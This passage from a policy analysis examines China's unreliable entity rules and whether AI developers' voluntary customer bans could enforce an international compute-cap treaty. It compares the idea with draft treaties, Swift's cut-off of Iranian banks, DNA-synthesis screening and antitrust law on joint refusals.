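China's 2020 rules on "unreliable entities" let the Ministry of Commerce punish foreign companies that break off normal dealings with Chinese ones or discriminate against them. A developer like Anthropic that refuses customers because they are Chinese-owned is an obvious candidate. The possible penalties include bans on trade with China and on investment there.

The ministry has already used these rules in response to a private company's choices, and its list is not limited to arms manufacturers. In February 2025 it added PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein, after investigating whether the company had boycotted cotton from Xinjiang. PVH's position was not wholly voluntary, because American law restricts imports made with materials from that region.

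There seems to be no report of China listing Anthropic or another AI developer for refusing Chinese customers. The closest thing to retaliation was the Chinese backlash against Claude Code in July 2026, which was a reaction to hidden tracking code in the tool, not directly to the ownership rule.

China currently seems to be using its lists mainly for bargaining. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of measures against 11 American entities by two months from 10 November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports the same extension for 16 entities that Chinese exporters could not supply with goods with both civilian and military uses. Both suspensions run out at about the same time as the American suspension of the Affiliates Rule. Listing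 Anthropic during the talks could put a much larger deal at risk.

A listing might not hurt Anthropic much, since it doesn't offer Claude in China and has little trade there to lose. Its cloud partners are more exposed, because Amazon depends on many Chinese merchants and Google sells advertising to Chinese exporters. Beijing could pressure them over the terms on which they sell Claude, though there is no sign that it has done so.

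Whether a ban is voluntary also matters under Chinese law. A 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out a foreign government's discriminatory measures against them. A developer that cut off a Chinese customer on the US government's orders could face such a claim. Anthropic could argue that its ownership rule is its own policy, not a government measure, but this defense would make it easier for China's Ministry of Commerce to treat Anthropic as an unreliable entity.

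## Whether company bans could enforce an AI treaty

Suppose an international AI treaty capped the size of training runs and a laboratory exceeded the cap. If OpenAI closed the laboratory's accounts for that reason, without being legally required to, it would be enforcing the treaty voluntarily.

No such treaty exists yet. The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that the summit between Presidents Trump and Xi that month ended without a binding agreement on AI. The two sides agreed only to keep talking and to discuss how to notify each other of AI incidents. The case for voluntary enforcement therefore has to rest on draft treaties, general law and the experience of other industries.

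### Company bans, countermeasures and duties on states

When one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may take a countermeasure, which means suspending some of its own obligations in return. The main rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the UN's International Law Commission drew up. They are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as binding custom. The injured state may act only to make the other state comply, and only in proportion to the injury. Except in urgent cases, it must first call on the other state to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate. It may not use force, and it must stop as soon as the other state complies.

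A company can't take a countermeasure, because it has no treaty obligations to suspend. It usually doesn't need to, either. If Google stops selling Gemini to a laboratory, it breaks no international obligation that would need excusing, but it still has to respect its contract with the laboratory and the competition laws of the countries where it does business.

The distinction is less clear when a government prompts the refusal. Under the same rules, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the law gives the company governmental authority, if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopts the conduct as its own. A Commerce Department order to close an account would clearly qualify, while a minister's praise for closing it probably wouldn't. An informal request is harder to classify. Even if the closure counts as the state's,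 it is unlawful only if it breaks an obligation, such as a promise in a trade agreement to let the customer buy the service. The government would then have to justify the closure as a countermeasure and follow the rules on notice and proportionality.

A treaty can also require states to bind their own firms by law. The best-known model is *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which is not a treaty but binds every state. Each state must pass and enforce laws that stop private groups from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It must also control exports and related services such as financing and transport, check end users, and punish violations. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*, the Council adopted the resolution unanimously to fill a gap in the law on terrorists.

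A shipping company in Rotterdam gets its duties from Dutch law, not directly from the resolution, which calls on states to inform industry of its duties under such laws. A shipping company that turns away a suspicious buyer may be obeying the law, making its own choice or both. An AI treaty on this model could lead to much the same account closures as voluntary enforcement, but a developer that didn't comply would risk a penalty.

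### What draft AI agreements require of companies

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek's R1 model took about four times as many operations.

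The draft puts these duties on states. Each state must not permit "any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits. The draft would affect companies through national law. Before a training run above the lower limit, a company's government would have to report the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. Inspectors could demand changes or withhold approval. Governments would punish banned research and might have to help place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. Employees could report violations even if they had signed a confidentiality agreement.

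Private developers have no role in the articles on disputes and enforcement. If the coalition's Executive Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware or call for sanctions. Individual states may go further by sabotaging, seizing or attacking equipment, but normally only after trying sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that members need not enforce the ban against countries outside the agreement, but must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to do so. In the draft agreement, this covers measures by other member states. If Anthropic cut off a laboratory in a non-member country on its own, the clause wouldn't clearly protect the company.

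A second draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also relies on states. Each state would have to prohibit the development, deployment, transfer and possession of dangerous AI systems, civilian or military. The ban on transfers might require a developer to refuse some sales, but again it would be refusing them because its government had outlawed them.

Voluntary enforcement could still be useful under the drafts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes two expectations in the existing literature about how states would respond to violations. Either they would use the usual tools of sanctions and the Security Council, or they would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure that let them shut it down. Finke assumes that the keys won't be available, so the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Company bans could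 add a modest material penalty by cutting off a violator's access to frontier models.

### The argument in five premises

The case for voluntary treaty enforcement depends on five premises:

1. Someone can identify violators reliably.
2. Developers can recognise those violators among their customers.
3. Losing access hurts a violator enough to change its conduct.
4. Developers will act against friends and rivals alike.
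5. A violator gets its access back when the violation ends.

A company's ban could not enforce an AI treaty against violators who can't be identified, and violators who have little need for the company's AI could ignore the ban. Enforcing the ban selectively would make it look like a trade weapon, and making it permanent would give violators no reason to stop breaking the treaty.

#### Finding the violator

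*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. Scher and colleagues would use chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers. But these methods mostly supply evidence to governments and treaty inspectors. Anthropic can't see inside a data centre in Guizhou, and if it accused a Chinese laboratory of an illegal training run there, many people would suspect a commercial motive.

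A developer could wait for an official finding of a violation before imposing a ban. This would work reasonably well for most countries, but not for the two that matter most, the United States and China. They are the first members of the Executive Council in the MIRI draft, and the council acts by consensus. Either could presumably block a finding against its own laboratory, and either could also block an inspection. A developer could rely on one government's evidence, but its ban would then be hard to distinguish from that government's policy.

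#### Recognising the customer

Company bans have a poor record of keeping out barred customers. Barred Chinese groups have reached Claude through subsidiaries, private subscriptions and resellers, and a laboratory that broke a treaty could try the same routes.

However, if an official finding named a laboratory, the developer could search for that laboratory, its subsidiaries and its known staff, rather than classify every business customer as an ownership rule requires. Cloud providers could search for the same names. The developer would probably catch the laboratory's official accounts within days but miss some of its engineers' private ones.

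#### Making the loss matter

A laboratory that can break a limit on frontier training probably has a good model of its own, and it can also use open-weight models. With the invented values used earlier, it would lose 10.5 out of 100 if every frontier developer banned it.

Violating the treaty can also shrink the penalty, because the illegal run may produce a model that replaces the banned one. Suppose the laboratory's best substitute was worth 85 and the illegal run produces a model worth 95. If the laboratory keeps 30 percent of its use of the banned model through evasion, its loss falls to 0.7 × (100 − 95) = 3.5. If the new model is worth 100 or more, the loss is zero. A ban therefore has to start while the laboratory is still training, when inspectors may not yet have finished their work.

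Supporters can reply that small losses add up. A laboratory might rely on a frontier model to write the software for its next training run, and losing access for six months could delay the project. A ban might also deter a laboratory that is undecided about going ahead, or persuade investors that the laboratory has become a risky investment. These are good reasons to add a ban to sanctions, but not to rely on it alone. If the laboratory thinks it has an even chance of being caught, its expected loss is only about 5, and it will go ahead with the run if it expects to gain more than that.

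#### Treating friends and rivals alike

A developer has commercial reasons to punish a competitor quickly and to forgive a large customer. It may also worry that cutting off an ally's national champion would anger its own government. Anthropic gave up revenue to exclude Chinese-controlled firms, but this is weak evidence that it would exclude a German firm, since many officials in Washington approved of excluding the Chinese ones.

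Bans based on customers' conduct give a little more reason for optimism. Anthropic has closed accounts it traced to officials of the United Arab Emirates and to a French advertising agency, and neither country is an American adversary. But those accounts were probably worth little to Anthropic. A developer would be more believable if it committed in advance to act on a named body's findings, so it couldn't choose its targets afterwards.

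#### Restoring access

The rules on countermeasures require a state to end them once the violator complies. The MIRI draft similarly requires protective actions to end without delay when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped. Neither rule binds a private company, so a developer could keep its ban on a laboratory indefinitely.

It is also hard to say when a violation has ended. The laboratory may have stopped training but kept the illegal model, or deleted it after someone made a copy. If the developer demands too little, the laboratory can finish the run, promise to behave, and regain access while keeping the benefits. If the developer demands proof that no copy exists anywhere, no laboratory can provide it. The best solution is probably for the treaty body to define what compliance requires and certify when a laboratory has met it, and for developers to promise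 in advance to accept that certificate.

### Four invented violations and non-violations

Assume that a treaty like the MIRI draft is in force, and that the United States, China and most of Europe have joined.

#### A Chinese laboratory breaks the treaty

If a private laboratory in Hangzhou carried out a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the treaty's limit, its conduct wouldn't automatically count as China's. But China would have promised to prevent such runs, so it would be in breach from the time the run exceeded the limit until the violation ended.

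If Chinese officials halt the run and punish the laboratory, an American company's ban adds little. If they deny that the run took place, China can probably block an official finding. OpenAI and Google could still refuse to serve the laboratory based on American evidence, but Anthropic already excludes the laboratory under its ownership rule, so it would have nothing more to withhold.

If developers cut off all Chinese-owned firms to put pressure on Beijing, they would punish companies like Heron Freight, which has never trained a large model and can't control what the Chinese government does. Chinese officials might not even mind, since they want companies to use Chinese technology. Banning only the Hangzhou laboratory would be fairer but easier for China to ignore.

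#### An allied country's firm breaks it

A laboratory in Lyon carries out the same illegal run. It buys Claude, GPT and Gemini openly, and no developer objects to its location or owners. It would therefore lose more from a ban than the Hangzhou laboratory would, and developers can find its accounts more easily.

Developers' willingness to act is much less certain. France might accuse American companies of using the treaty to cripple a European competitor, and some of those companies would benefit from the competitor's losses. It would help if a treaty body with French members had found that the competitor broke the treaty. Without such a finding, each developer would have good reason to wait for another to act first.

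If they did act together, a ban would be most likely to work in this case. The laboratory could turn to Chinese open-weight models, but it would have to rebuild its tools around them. It could also regain access soon after it complied, because no ownership rule prevents this.

#### The violator is a frontier developer

Now suppose an American company with one of the world's best models carries out the run. Its own model is at least nearly as good as any its competitors sell, so losing access to theirs would do it almost no harm.

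An AI developer that violated the treaty would depend far more on chips, data centres, investors and paying customers than on other developers. A cloud provider could halt the violator's training run by refusing to rent it computers, but some cloud providers are also its investors or competitors. The American government could halt the run too, and the treaty would require it to. Other developers have the least power to stop the run and the strongest commercial motive to do so. The violator would presumably also stop enforcing the treaty against others, so other violators could still buy from a frontier developer.

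#### A compliant Chinese firm remains barred

If a laboratory in Chengdu kept every training run below the treaty's limits, declared its chips and admitted inspectors, Anthropic would still refuse it as a customer because its owners are in China. Anthropic would treat the laboratory the same way if it broke the treaty.

Anthropic might reasonably keep the rule anyway, because a certificate about training runs doesn't address its concern that Beijing can compel Chinese companies to cooperate. But then Anthropic can't also use access to Claude as a reward for compliance. It would have to choose between guarding against compulsion and rewarding compliance, or exempt certified firms and accept some risk of compulsion.

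### How an ownership ban removes the reward for compliance

A ban gives a laboratory a reason to comply with a treaty only if complying gets it better access to models than violating. The reward for compliance is the value of the models it can use if it complies, minus the value of those it can use if it doesn't. The table shows this reward for the Chengdu laboratory, using the earlier invented values of 100 for the best model, 98 for a rival frontier model and 85 for an open-weight one. It assumes that 30 percent of any barred use of the best model continues through evasion.

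| Bans in force | If it complies | If it violates | Reward for compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| The best model's developer bars violators | 100 | 98.6 | 1.4 |
| All frontier developers bar violators | 100 | 89.5 | 10.5 |
| The best model's developer bars Chinese-owned firms | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0 |
| Same, and the other developers bar violators | 98.6 | 89.5 | 9.1 |
| All frontier developers bar Chinese-owned firms | 89.5 | 89.5 | 0 |

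If every frontier developer excluded Chinese-owned firms, the Chengdu laboratory would lose as much as it would under a joint ban on violators, but it would have no reason to obey the treaty, because it would be excluded whether or not it complied. The ban might still slow the laboratory down, which could be worth doing for other reasons.

An ownership rule at only one developer weakens this incentive much less. The reward falls only from 10.5 to 9.1, because the laboratory can still lose the other developers' models. OpenAI's willingness to sell to Chinese-owned firms undermines Anthropic's ban, but it would help enforce a treaty, because a developer can only threaten to withdraw models it already supplies.

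Developers could use an ownership ban to reward compliance by promising to lift it once China as a whole complied. The Chinese government would gain from this only if it wanted its companies to buy American models. An individual laboratory would still gain nothing by complying while others broke the rules.

### The Iranian banks and Swift

Swift is a member-owned cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. In March 2012 it disconnected some 30 Iranian banks as part of the effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It did so because the law required it, though people sometimes cite the case as an example of a private network punishing a state.

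On 15 March, the Council of the European Union banned specialised financial messaging for anyone "subject to an asset freeze", as quoted in Agence Europe's *EU denies banks access to SWIFT network* (2012). The ban took effect two days later, according to Mondaq's *EU decision leads to SWIFT disconnect of Iranian financial institutions*. Swift (2012) said that it was incorporated under Belgian law and had to comply. Its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called disconnecting the Iranian banks "an extraordinary and unprecedented step", according to DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012). Given that description, Swift seems unlikely to have disconnected them without being told to.

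The cut-off was powerful because Swift had no close substitute. Zawya's *SWIFT Cuts Off Sanctioned Iranian Banks From Global Payment System* reports that Swift's network included more than 10,000 institutions in 210 countries. Swift could also identify its targets easily because the EU had named the banks and each bank used its own code on the network. A frontier developer has neither advantage when a banned laboratory can use a competitor's model or conceal its identity by buying through a reseller.

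However, the ban covered only Iranian banks under EU sanctions, so others stayed connected. Iran also found slower ways to trade, such as taking payment for gas in Turkish lira and using the money to buy gold. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, but by then it had also endured an oil embargo and harsh American sanctions, so nobody can say how much the loss of Swift contributed.

Iranian banks could reconnect to Swift after the EU lifted many of its sanctions in January 2016 under the nuclear deal. But Swift suspended some of them again in November 2018, after Washington had left the deal and restored its own sanctions. The EU had not renewed its ban, and international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably fear that American developers would also cut it off despite its compliance, even if they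 had promised to restore its access.

### Customer screening by DNA companies

Companies that make DNA to order offer a better example of voluntary refusal. A scientist sends them a genetic sequence, and they send back the physical DNA. The service is useful for medicine but could also help someone build a dangerous virus. In 2006 a British newspaper ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London address.

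Five large suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009 and agreed to screen every gene order. Together they had about 80 percent of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009). Members check the customer as well as the sequence, keep records, and refuse or report suspicious orders. The American government published voluntary draft guidance the same month, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009).

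Screening gene synthesis orders was easier than enforcing an AI treaty would be, for several reasons. A few companies supplied most of the market, and none of them wanted to be known for selling a pathogen to a terrorist. The most important evidence was in the order itself. IGSC's founders had also consulted the FBI and the Departments of Homeland Security and State for more than three years, according to its *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. BGI, a Chinese company, later joined, so at least one shared safety rule has worked across the political divide with China.

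The obvious weakness was the 20 percent of the market that the members didn't supply. A customer whom all the members refuse needs only one willing supplier, and a careful attacker will go straight to a company that doesn't screen, so covering 80 percent of sales doesn't mean stopping 80 percent of dangerous orders. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis*, a later account, still puts the members' share at roughly 80 percent.

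The consortium itself also had weaknesses. A company has to demonstrate its screening when it joins but doesn't have to be retested afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) from EBRC, an American engineering biology group. The 2009 guidance covered only double-stranded DNA of 200 base pairs or more, so a buyer might have tried to assemble a dangerous gene from shorter pieces. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), suppliers in many places can fill orders for such pieces within 24 hours, which leaves little time for a careful check.

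DNA companies refuse orders when the product itself might do harm. Most treaty enforcement would mean refusing harmless services, such as translation or accounting help, to make a laboratory stop doing something else. That is closer to what happened to the Iranian banks. The DNA example fits better when the laboratory wants the model for the illegal work itself, such as writing training software. A developer could refuse that use on safety grounds even if it doubted that refusing would persuade the laboratory to stop.

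### Competition law and joint refusals

American law generally lets a company that acts alone choose its customers, though a monopolist has less freedom. If OpenAI reads a public finding against the Lyon laboratory and decides by itself to close the laboratory's accounts, it runs little risk under competition law. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to close the accounts, the laboratory may be able to sue them for a group boycott. The legal risk is greatest when companies with market power shut out a competitor by denying it something it needs.

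Companies that jointly refuse to supply a customer cannot rely on a good cause as a defence under antitrust law. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was unlawful, and would have been even if the copying was unlawful too. It objected that the guild acted as "an extra-governmental agency", with its own rules, trials and punishments. Developers that jointly judged and punished treaty violators would face much the same objection.

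The developers would have some defenses. Courts no longer condemn every joint refusal automatically, and a narrow ban based on an independent finding would be much easier to defend than the guild's private trials. The DNA companies' common protocol doesn't seem to have led to a major antitrust case, perhaps because they screened for a specific danger and most of the customers they refused weren't competitors. The Lyon laboratory does compete with frontier developers, so it would have a stronger complaint.

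Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may discourage even beneficial cooperation on safety. Felstead identifies restrictions on output, division of markets and exchanges of information as particular concerns. In enforcing a treaty, developers would probably face less antitrust risk from telling each other which server addresses a violator uses than from agreeing on how to respond. If they automatically refused everyone on a shared list, they would find it hard to defend the list as only an exchange of information.

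In the table, a ban by the best model's developer alone is worth only 1.4 as a reward for compliance, compared with 10.5 for a ban by all developers. Only the wider ban would put real pressure on a violator, but it is also the most likely to need an agreement between competitors. Developers could achieve the same effect if they all decided separately to impose bans, but each would be tempted to keep selling while the others gave up the revenue.

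### What a statute or treaty could change

A statute could protect developers from antitrust claims when they jointly refuse to serve a treaty violator. The Defense Production Act provides a similar antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved and supervises. For AI, the protection could apply only after an official finding and expire unless renewed. It could also exclude any agreement on prices or on customers unrelated to the treaty. The refusal would remain voluntary, so a developer could still choose to serve the violator.

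A treaty modelled on Resolution 1540 would require each member to make its developers and cloud providers refuse service to any laboratory that the treaty body named. No company could then gain by serving a laboratory that its competitors refused, and resellers would risk legal penalties as well as closed accounts. But enforcement would no longer be voluntary, and governments would have to make sure that their orders complied with trade agreements and the limits on countermeasures. They could avoid some disputes by agreeing in the treaty that such refusals are lawful.

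The treaty could also protect companies from retaliation. The MIRI draft bars members from taking reprisals against a state for a properly limited protective action. A similar promise for developers would stop China from putting a company on its unreliable entity list for refusing to serve the Hangzhou laboratory after an official finding. The promise shouldn't cover Anthropic's refusal to serve the Chengdu laboratory, because that laboratory has complied.

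A developer could already write a conditional rule into its own terms, promising to refuse any organisation that a named treaty body finds in violation and to restore access within, say, 30 days of a certificate of compliance. Because the developer would be acting alone, the risk under competition law would be small, and organisations would know in advance that a violation would end their access and how they could regain it. The promise would do little to deter a laboratory that could download an equally good open-weight model, so governments would also have to decide whether the treaty should restrict the publication of new ones.
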